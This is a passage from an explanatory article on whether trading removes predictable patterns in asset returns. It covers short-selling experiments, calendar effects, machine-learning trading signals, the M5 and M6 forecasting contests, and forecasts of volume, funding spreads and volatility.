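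Obstacles to arbitrage could explain why returns from a published signal fall clearly in the United States but not elsewhere. Short selling is harder in many countries, and a fund manager who reads an American journal may trade only American shares. But large markets such as London and Tokyo have plenty of professional traders, so if everyone simply read the paper and traded on it, returns should clearly fall there too. Part of the difference may be statistical, because even a large decline is hard to detect in a short history with few stocks.

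### An experiment with short selling

Neither publication dates nor the years in which trading became cheap were random. The US Securities and Exchange Commission came closer to a true experiment with a pilot programme called Regulation SHO. For decades a rule had restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. The Commission ranked the shares in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies, by trading volume and suspended the rule for every third one. The pilot ran from May 2005 until 2007, when the Commission abolished the rule for all shares.

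In *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020) compared 11 well-known return patterns in the pilot shares and the others. During the pilot, the combined long-short return was 72 basis points a month lower in the pilot shares. The whole effect came from the short side, the shares that the patterns marked as overpriced. This fits the earlier example, in which predictable falls persist because traders cannot sell short.

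The shares were chosen almost at random, so other events of 2005–2007 should have affected both groups alike. This lets the study identify a cause, which the before-and-after comparisons cannot do. However, that cause is easier arbitrage, and the pilot did not change what traders knew.

The effect is surprisingly large. It exceeds the 58 basis points that McLean and Pontiff's predictors earned on average before any decay, even though the rule only restricted the timing of short sales. Karl Diether, Kuan-Hui Lee and Ingrid Werner found in 2009 that short selling increased in the pilot shares but that their daily returns and volatility did not change. Both findings can be true, because a fall in overpriced shares might not show up in the average of all pilot shares. Still, the pilot provided only about 26 monthly returns, so a few unusual months could change their average a lot.

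A broader criticism is that researchers have reused the pilot many times. Davidson Heath, Matthew Ringgenberg, Mehrdad Samadi and Ingrid Werner point out in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023) that each new study tests a different outcome on the same division of shares. If the pilot had no effect on any of 100 unrelated outcomes, about five would still appear significant at the 5% level. To keep the chance of even one false result at 5%, researchers would need t-statistics of about 3.5 instead of 2. Heath and his coauthors conclude that many published findings from the pilot may be false positives.

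This objection is strongest for outcomes only distantly related to the rule, such as how companies invest or report their profits. Overpricing is one of the first things easier short selling should affect, so the result from Chu and colleagues was more plausible before anyone looked at the data. But it is still one estimate from one short period, and nobody can run the pilot again.

### Calendar effects

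Returns have also had seasonal patterns, the closest financial equivalent of the Christmas peak in toy sales. In 1976 Michael Rozeff and William Kinney reported that returns on US shares between 1904 and 1974 averaged about 3.5% in January and 0.4% in other months. The effect was strongest in small companies. A common explanation is that investors sell losing shares in December to reduce their taxes, which depresses prices until the new year.

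Kenneth French reported in 1980 that, from 1953 to 1977, the S&P index fell by an average of 0.17% between Friday's close and Monday's, while the other days had positive average returns.

Traders can weaken the January effect by buying small companies' shares in late December, which raises their prices before January starts. The Monday effect was too small to cover the trading costs of the time, but people who already planned to sell could benefit at no extra cost by selling on Friday instead of Monday. William Schwert's 2003 review of return patterns found that the Monday effect had largely disappeared since its publication. The January effect in small companies had weakened, but some evidence showed that it still existed. One reason part of it might survive is that small companies' shares are expensive to trade.

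Other calendar patterns lasted longer. Robert Ariel reported in 1987 that US share returns were concentrated around the start of the month, and John McConnell and Wei Xu found in 2008 that the pattern had continued. From 1926 to 2005, investors on average earned no reward for holding shares outside the four days around the turn of the month. The effect also appeared in 31 of the 35 countries they examined. Regular salary and pension payments might explain it, but McConnell and Xu found no sign of extra buying in trading volume or fund flows.

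In 2008, Steven Heston and Ronnie Sadka reported that a stock that did better than others in one March tended to do so again in later Marches, for up to twenty years. This is an even closer parallel to retail seasonality, because a seasonal naive forecast uses the same information. Publicity alone therefore does not remove every calendar pattern, at least not quickly.

Researchers also dispute how many of these patterns were real. If someone searches returns by day, week, month, holiday or phase of the month, some combination will look impressive by chance. In 2001, Ryan Sullivan, Allan Timmermann and Halbert White tested calendar rules on 100 years of daily data. They found that individual rules looked highly significant, but none remained significant after accounting for the thousands of rules that researchers could have tried. If they are right, some calendar effects faded because they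 were flukes, not because traders exploited them.

Even at its strongest, the January effect was weak compared with seasonal patterns in retail sales. If monthly returns had a standard deviation of 6%, the 3-point January difference explained about 2% of their variance. In the earlier example of a product that sells 400 units a week, the December peak explained 97%. Most of this gap therefore existed before any academic described the January effect. Earlier traders may have removed a larger pattern, but no one can tell from the published record.

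### Signals found by neural networks and language models

Several studies report that the profits of machine-learning strategies have fallen over time. The three below document this decline but do not identify its cause, because none has a control group of shares or markets that were closed to traders using such models.

Fischer and Krauss (2017), in *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, trained an LSTM on the shares in the S&P 500. The network took each share's last 240 daily returns as input and estimated the probability that the share would do better than the median the next day. Every day the strategy bought the ten shares with the highest probabilities and sold short the ten with the lowest. Fischer and Krauss trained a new network for each year on about three years of earlier data, using roughly 255,000 sequences to fit some 2,750 weights.

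From December 1992 to October 2015, the LSTM strategy earned 0.46% a day before costs and 0.26% after them. A logistic regression, a linear baseline for yes-or-no outcomes, earned 0.26% before costs and 0.06% after. A random forest earned nearly as much as the LSTM, with 0.43% before costs and 0.23% after.

The averages conceal a steep decline. The table shows the total profit after costs from investing an average of one dollar each day.

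| Period | LSTM | LSTM, approximate profit per day | Random forest |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1993–2000 | Over $11 | 0.55% | Over $8 |
| 2001–2009 | $4 | 0.18% | $5.60 |
| 2010–October 2015 | About zero | About zero | Loss of over $1 |

Fischer and Krauss suggest that similar strategies spread among professionals and eroded the profits. LSTMs were introduced only in 1997, and few traders could have run them before fast graphics processors became available in the late 2000s. Yearly retraining makes it unlikely that profits fell because the model was outdated. The random forest's profits also jumped in the 2008–2009 crisis, as one would expect if arbitrageurs were short of money.

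Since trading costs were 0.20% a day, the LSTM must still have earned about 0.20% a day before costs after 2010, down from 0.75% in the 1990s. The remaining signal was about as large as the cost of trading on it, which is also the point where competition among many traders stops in the worked example.

But two features of the test exaggerate the early profits. First, it assumes a constant cost of 5 basis points per trade. Until 1997, US exchanges quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar, so the bid-ask spread on a $40 share was at least 12.5 cents. Each purchase or sale then cost half the spread, or about 16 basis points, and the four trades needed to open and close both sides of the portfolio cost about 0.62% of its value. Those costs would have left 0.13% a day in the 1990s instead of 0.55%.

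The shares the LSTM bought had typically fallen sharply over the previous few days, and those it sold short had risen. A simple rule that bought the biggest losers of the past five days and sold the biggest winners earned 0.23% per day before costs and explained just over half of the variance in the LSTM's returns. Bid-ask spreads create small false reversals in recorded prices, and these shrink when spreads narrow, so some of the decline in the LSTM's returns may reflect the move to smaller price steps in 1997 and 2001. Economists had published the reversal pattern in 1990, before the test began, so at least that part of the signal was public throughout the profitable years.

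A more recent example comes from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), in which Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They used headlines from October 2021 onwards, after the model's training data ended, so that it could not have memorised the outcomes. A strategy that bought after good news and sold short after bad news was profitable before costs, with stronger results for small companies and bad news. In a later version of the paper, the strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio fell from about 6.5 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.7 in 2022, 2.3 in 2023 and 1.2 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang consider this decline consistent with investors' growing use of language models.

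The dates only partly fit that explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after most of the fall from 6.5 to 3.7. The first and last figures also cover very short periods. A Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2 when measured over three months and about 1.5 over five months, so the difference between the first and last figures is only about twice its standard error.

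Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, looked for the same kind of decay in a time-series foundation model, using second-by-second prices for US shares and cryptocurrencies. Zhang retuned the first version of TimesFM each week on recent data, then estimated the Sharpe ratios of the strategy as traded and of the best strategy anyone could build on the model. Both ratios fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, and the gap between them widened. Zhang interprets this as the market gradually absorbing the signals of foundation models while competitors found better ways to use them.

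The decline shows no abrupt change when Google released the first version of TimesFM or its successor. Traders might have adopted the models slowly, but the decline began in early 2023, and Google's researchers first described TimesFM publicly that October. Its users therefore cannot have caused the first months of the decline, although traders with other models might have found the same patterns. The estimate of the best possible Sharpe ratio is also weak evidence of competition because it relies on the assumption that competition quickly removes one kind of uncertainty.

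The reported decline begins a year before the strategy could have started trading. Each weekly tuning is supposed to use the latest 12 months of data, and the data begin in January 2023, so trading could not have started until January 2024.

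## Forecasting contests on retail sales and on financial assets

Published studies of trading signals can leave out the models that failed. Forecasting contests avoid this because the organisers score every entry on data entrants have not seen. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia, has organised a series of these contests since 1982. The fifth, M5, used sales data from the American retailer Walmart, and the sixth, M6, used shares and investment funds.

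### M5: sales at ten Walmart stores

M5 ran from March to June 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in three states, along with prices, promotions and special events (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). For the final ranking, teams had 1,941 days of history and forecast the next 28.

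The sales form a hierarchy. The 30,490 combinations of product and store add up to totals for products, departments, categories, stores and states, and finally to one total for all ten stores. This gives 42,840 series at 12 levels. The error for each series is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 \text{ over the 28 test days}}{\text{average of } (y_t - y_{t-1})^2 \text{ over the training data}}}$$

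This resembles MASE with $m = 1$, but it uses squared errors. Under absolute errors, a team could have done well by forecasting zero for every slow-selling product, and squaring the errors prevented this. The organisers weighted the series within each level by revenue, then gave the 12 levels equal weight in the average.

The best simple benchmark was exponential smoothing, which averages past sales with more weight on recent days and can include a trend and a weekly cycle. The organisers fitted it to each product in each store and added up the forecasts. According to *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of simple retail forecasting methods, the winner's error was 22.4% lower than the benchmark's, but the benchmark beat 92.5% of the 5,507 teams. In the organisers' final results, each of the top fifty teams beat the benchmark by more than 14%, but only about 36% of all teams beat the seasonal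 naive forecast.

The winner's advantage differed greatly between levels.

| Sales of | Number of series | Benchmark's error | Winner's error | Reduction |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| All ten stores | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| One store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| One department in one store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| One product in all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| One product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

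Adding up the sales of many products cancels much of their individual noise and leaves the patterns they share, such as the weekly cycle and holidays. For a single product in a single store, random variation dominates, and the winner was only 3% more accurate than the benchmark. This small margin does not mean that sales are unpredictable, because the benchmark, exponential smoothing, already captures a product's usual sales and weekday pattern.

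Most of the leading teams used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds a sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The winner averaged the forecasts of 220 models built with LightGBM, a software package for such trees, and trained each model on all the products in a store or in one part of it. The second-placed team used a neural network to adjust its LightGBM forecasts, and the third-placed team averaged the forecasts of 43 LSTMs, a type of neural network.

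M5 covered one retailer and one test month. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) compared M5's sales patterns with those of grocery chains in Ecuador and Greece and found only small differences, so the data look typical.

### Retail forecasting since M5

Neural networks now forecast retail sales about as accurately as tree models. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) tuned LightGBM, a tree model, and a neural "world model" on nine data sets, including M5, from four retailers. The world model condenses each product's recent history into a set of numbers, then updates them one period at a time using the planned prices and promotions.

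LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the world model on six of the nine data sets for heavily promoted products, and on six each for fast sellers and products with long histories. The world model was clearly more accurate on six data sets for products with short histories. For existing products that the researchers had left out of training, the world model's forecasts were within 11% of actual sales, whereas LightGBM's were sometimes as low as two thirds of actual sales.

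The simple average of the two models had the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of data set and level of detail. The comparison also included the foundation models TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. But six of the nine data sets came from one supermarket chain, and Iyer and Dabbeeru advise retailers to repeat every comparison on their own data.

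The best foundation models clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast and statistical models fitted to each series on two broader public benchmarks. Salesforce researchers introduced GIFT-Eval in 2024, with about 144,000 series from seven fields, including sales. Amazon researchers introduced fev-bench in 2025, with 100 tasks, 46 of which supply extra information such as prices or promotions. Amazon's Chronos-2, which can take planned promotions into account, led fev-bench when the model was released in October 2025.

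These rankings average over many fields, so they do not show whether a foundation model would beat a tree model tuned to one retailer's sales. A model's pretraining data may also have included public sales data, which would inflate its score. Still, a retailer without the staff to tune a model can now get a good forecast from a pretrained one.

### M6: forecasting and investing in real time

M6 used 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and track, for example, a country's stock market, government bonds or gold. The contest ran in 12 four-week rounds from March 2022 to February 2023 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). Teams submitted entries before each round began, so the results could not have been in any model's training data.

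For each asset, teams gave the probabilities that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the second-lowest fifth, and so on. The ranked probability score (RPS) measures the error:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} (Q_j - F_j)^2$$

Here $F_j$ is the forecast probability that the asset ends in fifth $j$ or lower, and $Q_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. It scores 0.24 when an asset ends in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 for the fifths next to those and 0.08 for the middle one. Each fifth contains 20 assets, so the benchmark always averages 0.16. A team that picked a fifth at random for each asset and gave it a probability of 100% would average 0.32, twice the benchmark's error.

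Teams also chose a portfolio, buying assets or selling them short, with positions totaling between 25% and 100% of their imaginary capital. The score was the total return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns, and the benchmark portfolio held 1% in each asset. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) converted these scores into annual Sharpe ratios.

| 163 teams that entered from the start | Forecasts (RPS, lower is better) | Portfolios (Sharpe ratio) |
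|--|--|--|
| Benchmark | 0.160 | 0.03 |
| Median team | 0.162 | −0.09 |
| Best team | 0.1565 | 2.58 |
| Teams that beat the benchmark | 38 (23.3%) | 47 (28.8%) |
| Teams that beat it in all 12 rounds | 3 | 0 |

Only 11 teams, or 6.7%, beat both benchmarks. The most accurate team's error was 2.2% lower than the error from assigning equal probabilities, while the average team's was about 12% higher. The equal-weighted portfolio gained 0.5% over the year. Of the teams, 58% lost money, although 69% did better than the S&P 500, which fell by 4.4%.

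Overconfidence explains some of the poor forecasts. Even among the 38 teams that beat the benchmark, outcomes they gave a probability above 30% happened less often than forecast. The average of all the teams' forecasts beat the benchmark, though most individual teams did not. Averaging pulls extreme probabilities towards 20%, which helps when the signal is weak.

Some teams used complex models without success. Mashlakov's *Never Have I Ever ... Won M6 competition?* describes replacing linear models with a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network designed for forecasting. The results improved but still did not beat equal probabilities. Among the top fifth of forecasting teams, 14 used machine learning and 12 used conventional time-series methods. We can't tell which approach worked better without knowing how many teams tried each.

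### Accurate forecasts without knowing the direction

A team could beat the forecasting benchmark without predicting which assets would rise. *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023), which describes one M6 entry, points out that an efficient market does not require all assets to have the same distribution of returns. A volatile share is more likely than a bond fund to end in the top fifth of returns, and also in the bottom fifth. The most extreme case in M6 was a fund that tracks the expected volatility of the S&P 500. From 2015 to 2020 it ended in the top or bottom fifth about 91% of the time, compared with the 40% probability that the benchmark assigns.

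Suppose half of the assets are volatile shares and half are steady funds, with the following true probabilities.

| | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | RPS with true probabilities | RPS with equal probabilities |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Volatile share | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| Steady fund | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.127 | 0.132 |

A forecaster who knows only these probabilities scores 0.155 on average, 3.1% better than the benchmark. That is a larger improvement than the best M6 team achieved, but these forecasts give no indication of which assets to buy.

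Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, used this approach in the contest, combining the past frequencies for shares or funds as a group with those for each asset. The forecasts scored 0.1573 and placed eighth. Vilar concludes that such forecasts are of little use for investing because the gain comes from nearly symmetric distributions.

The economist Filip Staněk finished fourth in the forecasting contest with a neural network that learned to design a small model for this kind of task. Peter Cotton, chief data scientist at the investment firm Intech, came within 0.0002 points of fourth place without a forecasting model. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Worldwide Forecasting Contest Supports Efficient Market Hypothethis*, Cotton's entry relied on option prices and beat 96% of participants. Those prices reflect traders' volatility forecasts, which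 anyone can look up.

The result suggests that even the best teams knew little that options traders had not already put into prices.

### Luck, skill and the weak link to profit

A Sharpe ratio of 2.58 over many years would be outstanding for a professional fund. But a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so the luckiest of 163 independent teams with no skill would reach about 2.7 on average.

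Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the results were compatible with all teams having the same expected Sharpe ratio. The standard test is unreliable for so many teams and so few days, and it wrongly found a difference in every simulated contest between equally skilled teams. Staněk therefore compared the real results with artificial contests in which a coin toss for each team in each round decided whether to reverse all of its positions. This comparison gave a p-value of 0.926, so the differences between teams were no larger than chance would produce.

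Staněk also simulated teams that bought 38 random assets and sold short 33 others. On the contest's scale, the 99th percentile of scores was 29.8 for the simulated teams and 26.2 for the real ones. These results don't rule out skill, because a team with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would be happy with, would typically end the year only one standard error above zero.

Across the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, Makridakis and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between forecasting and investment scores. A team could forecast volatility well without knowing which assets to buy. Many teams also treated the two tasks separately, and only 59 of the 163 built portfolios that clearly followed their forecasts.

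The organisers argue that accurate forecasts could have been worth more. They used a risk model to build new portfolios from the forecasts of the ten most accurate teams, which raised the average ratio of return to risk from 0.23 to 0.87. But they chose those ten teams after seeing the returns, so the improvement does not show that anyone could have picked the right forecasts in advance.

Later tests on the same data have a similar problem. *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025) reports a score of 5.045, compared with 0.453 for the benchmark. The higher score corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.3, which luck could easily produce in one year. The returns were also already public when the method was tested.

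### Who enters, and what they try to win

The M6 results are weak evidence of what the best trading firms can do. About 60% of participants were independent researchers, consultants or data scientists, 25% worked in industry and 15% were academics. Someone with a profitable signal had little reason to use it for a share of $300,000 in prizes, since an extra 1% a year on a $1 billion fund is worth $10 million. Makridakis and colleagues asked for only brief descriptions of methods because they expected experts to stay away if they had to reveal more.

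In M5, by contrast, participants published about 650 notebooks of code and comments. A team that shared a good method could lose its place in the ranking, but sharing the method could not change the Walmart sales being forecast.

The prizes also affected how much risk teams took. Only the top five in each category won a full-year prize, so a team lost nothing by finishing last instead of sixth. Schneider and colleagues contrast this with professional managers, who want to keep clients and collect fees for many years.

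Staněk shows that a team without any skill can improve its chances of a prize by responding to the ranking. A team that trails a leader who has mostly bought assets should sell short, because copying the leader would preserve the gap. The leader should move closer to its rivals' positions. Both strategies may work without raising the team's expected return, so a poor average result in M6 doesn't show that the teams tried to earn steady profits and failed.

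Many teams also lost interest. Of the 163, only 26 submitted a new entry in every round, and 39 submitted once and never updated it. The organisers kept using the last entry, so in later rounds they often scored forecasts more than six months old. On the other hand, teams paid no trading costs, which made profits easier to earn than in a real market. In its 2022 announcement, the International Institute of Forecasters acknowledged that participants would not risk their own money and that one year was too short to account properly for rare, extreme returns.

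### Comparing the two contests

In M5, the contest on retail sales, 7.5% of teams beat the most accurate of 24 benchmarks, which used each product's sales history. In M6, the contest on financial assets, 23.3% beat a benchmark that used no information about the assets. The higher share in M6 therefore does not show that returns are easier to forecast than sales.

The winning margins, 22.4% in M5 and 2.2% in M6, are more informative, but they aren't directly comparable because M5 takes the square root of the average squared error and M6 does not. Without the root, the M5 winner's margin would be about 40%.

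Nine of M5's 12 levels are also totals for departments or larger groups, in which much of the noise cancels out. A single share is probably best compared with one product in one store, where the winner beat the benchmark by 3.4%, or about 7% in squared errors. The 7% margin is still three times the best in M6, and M5's benchmark was much stronger.

Even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of trading, because the contests differed in their tasks, entrants and prizes. A more controlled test would apply the same models to returns and to series that traders cannot profit from directly, such as trading volume in the same shares.

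## The same methods on returns, volume, volatility and funding spreads

Wan and colleagues ran a test like this on 1,000 US stocks. They used hourly data from 2015 to early 2026 and trained the same network on two tasks: forecasting each stock's return over the next hour, and forecasting the change in its trading volume.

### Hourly returns and trading volume

The network was a small transformer with about 380,000 weights. It received the last 96 hourly values of the series it forecast and no information about other stocks. Wan and colleagues trained it on data up to late 2022, tested it on later data, and repeated the training three times from different random starts. They tried training it for a small squared error, for a high IC (a good ranking of the stocks in each hour), and for a mixture of the two.

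| Target | Training goal | Variation of forecasts relative to outcomes | IC |
|--|--|--|--|
| Return | Squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| Return | Ranking | 25.3 | 0.124 |
| Return | Both | 1.84 | 0.126 |
| Volume change | Squared error | 0.391 | 0.530 |
| Volume change | Ranking | 0.233 | 0.550 |
| Volume change | Both | 0.391 | 0.538 |

With the usual squared-error training, the return forecasts varied 2.7% as much as the returns, and their IC was less than a tenth of the IC for volume. The squared ICs imply that the forecasts explained roughly 0.2% of the variation between stocks in returns and 28% in volume. Simple fitted models also did much worse on returns, with a median R² of 56% on the 97 public benchmark settings but an R² of 0.44% on hourly returns. A better model might find more, so 0.44% is a lower bound on what is predictable.

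Volume is partly predictable as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the logarithm of a stock's hourly volume is a fixed typical level plus independent noise. After an unusually busy hour, volume will probably fall, and a forecaster who knows the typical level can explain half of the variance in the changes. If share prices moved around a fixed level in the same way, returns would be equally predictable until traders removed most of the reversal by trading on it. The reversal in volume persists because nobody can buy or sell volume itself.

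Returns were not completely unpredictable either. Training the network to rank stocks raised their IC from 0.046 to about 0.125, so training on squared error had missed more than half of the ranking information the network could find. Wan and colleagues explain that squared error adds up each stock's error separately and contains no term that compares stocks. In their example, the forecasts for two stocks each have a correlation of 0.3 with that stock's own return, which fixes the squared error. The chance of ranking the two stocks correctly can be 52% or 69%, depending on how each forecast relates to the other stock's return. A perfect forecast of the signal would do well on both scores, but training on noisy data can only select among imperfect forecasts, so the result depends on which score is used.

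An IC of 0.126 is suspiciously high for a signal that anyone could trade on. Wan and colleagues used the forecasts to build long-short portfolios. With the mixed training goal, the average hourly gain was 0.17 times its standard deviation, or an annual Sharpe ratio of about 7 if the hourly gains are independent. They did not subtract trading costs, although such a portfolio changes its positions every hour. Much of the signal may therefore be too small to trade on profitably, like the false reversals that bid-ask spreads create in recorded prices.

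Wan and colleagues also trained twelve standard forecasting models on the returns. Eight are transformers. Another, DLinear, is a linear baseline that splits the recent history into a smooth trend and a remainder and takes a weighted sum of each.

| Model | IC, trained for squared error | IC, trained for ranking |
|--|--|--|
| DLinear | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Average of the eight transformers | 0.048 | 0.122 |
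| Best transformer | 0.118 | 0.148 |
| Worst transformer | −0.011 | 0.096 |

With squared-error training, DLinear ranked stocks better than seven of the eight transformers. Training the models for ranking instead removed most of DLinear's lead over the average transformer, so the transformers could represent the pattern but usually failed to learn it from squared errors. The best transformer, which rescales each stretch of history before processing it, beat DLinear with both training goals, but with squared errors its lead was no larger than the variation in DLinear's score between training runs. Wan and colleagues report this comparison only for returns. Repeating it on volume would better test whether a weak signal favours linear models.

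### Returns and funding spreads in one benchmark

In August 2026, the Office of Financial Research, the part of the US Treasury that monitors risks to the financial system, published a broader comparison, *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (Bejarano, Desai and colleagues, 2026). They assembled 25 data sets covering seven asset classes, from shares and government bonds to options, as well as bank balance sheets. They cleaned each data set following a leading paper on that market, then ran about a dozen methods on the same data. Every method forecast each series using only that series' past values.

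The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) groups the methods into families. The table shows results for three classical statistical methods and six deep-learning methods. R² is measured against the historical average, which therefore scores zero.

| | Historical average | Classical | Deep learning |
|--|--|--|--|
| Returns (12 data sets): median R² | 0 | −3.8% | −2.9% |
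| Returns: mean R² | 0 | −7.9% | −25.8% |
| Returns: median MASE | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Funding spreads (5 data sets): median R² | 0 | 56.9% | 62.4% |
| Funding spreads: mean R² | 0 | 42.8% | 54.1% |
| Funding spreads: median MASE | 1.78 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

No family of methods had a better R² than the historical average on returns. Deep learning's mean R² was much worse than its median, so it must have failed badly on a few data sets. However, its median MASE was slightly better than the historical average's. This may be because MASE uses absolute errors, which favour forecasts near the median return, while rare extreme returns pull the historical average away from the median.

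If a series is pure noise, copying its last value gives errors about √2 times as large as forecasting its historical average, so the average has a MASE of about 0.71. The historical average scored 0.75 on returns, close to the value expected for noise. On funding spreads it scored 1.78, so the spreads must stay far from their long-run average for long periods.

The high R² on spreads therefore comes partly from how R² is calculated. When a series drifts away from its average, even a forecast that copies the latest value can beat the average, as it does on the price level of the S&P 500. But the deep-learning methods did more than copy the latest value. Their median MASE was 29% below that of the classical methods, and their median R² was 5.5 percentage points higher. These gains over the classical methods are smaller than the doubling in predictive accuracy that the office describes. The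 results come from only five data sets.

### Why arbitrage leaves the spreads in place

A funding spread is a gap between two prices that would be equal if arbitrage cost nothing. *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository (FTSFR)* lists five. One compares the price of a Treasury bond with that of a futures contract on it. Another measures deviations from covered interest parity, the condition that two ways of borrowing dollars cost the same.

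A Japanese company that needs dollars for a week can borrow them directly. It can also borrow yen, exchange them for dollars, and agree today on the rate at which it will change the dollars back. The second route carries no currency risk, so both should cost the same. If the second route costs more, a bank can profit by borrowing dollars directly and lending them to companies that use it.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks kept this gap close to zero. It has often been wider since then, because the trade adds to a bank's total assets, and leverage rules require the bank to have capital of, say, 3% of those assets, however safe they are. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year on that capital, every trade has to earn at least 0.3% a year, or 30 basis points, so a gap of 25 basis points persists even though every bank can see it. The cost of capital has the same effect as trading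 costs in the earlier example of competing traders.

The cost rises on known dates. Regulators in several countries have measured banks' leverage from their balance sheets on the last day of the quarter, which gives banks a reason to shrink just before that day. Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan found in 2018 that deviations from covered interest parity were larger for contracts that spanned a quarter-end. Suppose borrowing through the second route costs an extra 140 basis points, at an annual rate, on the last night of the quarter. Averaged over seven nights, that adds 20 basis points to a one-week contract that includes that night. The quoted one-week spread therefore jumps by 20 basis points one week before each quarter ends and drops back afterwards.

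Traders can't earn this seasonal jump by holding a contract, because each day's quote is for a new contract and the price of every contract that covers the quarter-end already includes the extra cost. To profit from the wide spread, a bank would have to lend across that night, when its balance sheet is most expensive to use. Storage costs preserve the winter rise in natural gas prices in a similar way. Forecasting a funding spread mostly means forecasting the cost of arbitrage, which traders cannot compete away. The office notes that such spreads also tend to widen when markets come under strain, which is why it monitors them.

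The benchmark's other eight data sets, which include banks' cash holdings and leverage, show that series nobody trades are not always easy to forecast. The median R² was only 3% for classical methods and 4% for deep learning. But the typical MASE was less than half that of the historical average, so these series look more predictable by MASE than by R².

### Why volatility clusters

Traders do not set volatility directly the way they set a spread. Researchers usually measure it as realized volatility, the square root of the sum of squared five-minute returns over a trading day. That sum, called the realized variance, is about 0.00025 for a typical large US stock, which makes the realized volatility about 1.6% a day.

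Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026), the realized variance of 40 US stocks had an average correlation of 0.60 with its value one day earlier and 0.10 with its value 22 trading days earlier. Important news often comes in series. When a bank fails, for instance, investors spend the following weeks finding out which other banks made the same loans. Falling prices can also force investors who trade with borrowed money to sell, which moves prices again.

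Knowing that tomorrow will be turbulent does not tell a trader whether to buy or sell. If a share is as likely to rise by 3% as to fall by 3%, its expected return is zero, just as on a quiet day when the moves are 0.5%. An investor can still use the forecast to keep risk constant by holding fewer shares on turbulent days. But reducing holdings does not push volatility back towards normal in the way that buying before an expected rise lifts today's price. If many funds sell at once because volatility has risen, they may even make the market more turbulent. When traders bet on volatility with options, their competition affects the option's price rather than how much the share moves.

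The standard linear baseline for realized volatility is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009. It forecasts tomorrow's volatility $\sigma_{t+1}$ from the latest day's volatility and the averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days:

$$\hat\sigma_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\sigma_t + \beta_2\,\bar\sigma_{5} + \beta_3\,\bar\sigma_{22}$$

Suppose the intercept is 0.1 and the weights on daily, weekly and monthly volatility are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. If volatility was 3% today and averaged 2% over the week and 1.5% over the month, the forecast for tomorrow is 2.1%. The forecast rises only partway after one volatile day but stays higher for weeks after a volatile month. A common variant, Log-HAR, applies the same formula to the logarithm of volatility, which reduces the influence of a few extreme days on the coefficients.

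Brini found that Log-HAR forecasts had a squared correlation with realized volatility of 0.52 one day ahead, 0.29 five days ahead and 0.06 at 22 days. In Pesaran's data on S&P 500 futures, the previous day's return explained half a percent of the variation in returns, about a hundredth of the one-day figure for volatility. By the least-squares formula, estimating HAR's three slopes from 1,000 days lowers R² by only about 0.14 percentage points when the true R² is 52%.

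### Foundation models against a three-term regression

With so much signal, one might expect neural networks to do better on volatility than on returns. Brini tested nine foundation models and eight econometric models on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The foundation models worked zero-shot from up to 1,000 days of history, and the econometric models used the latest 1,000 days to estimate their coefficients again each day. The main score was QLIKE, which compares the realized variance $V$ with the forecast variance $\hat V$:

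$$\text{QLIKE} = \frac{V}{\hat V} - \ln\frac{V}{\hat V} - 1$$

QLIKE is zero for a perfect forecast. If the variance turns out twice as high as forecast, the score is 0.31, and if it turns out half as high, the score is 0.19, so QLIKE penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. The table shows each model's loss divided by that of Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets, so values below 1 mean the model did better.

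| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days | 22 days |
|--|--|--|--|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
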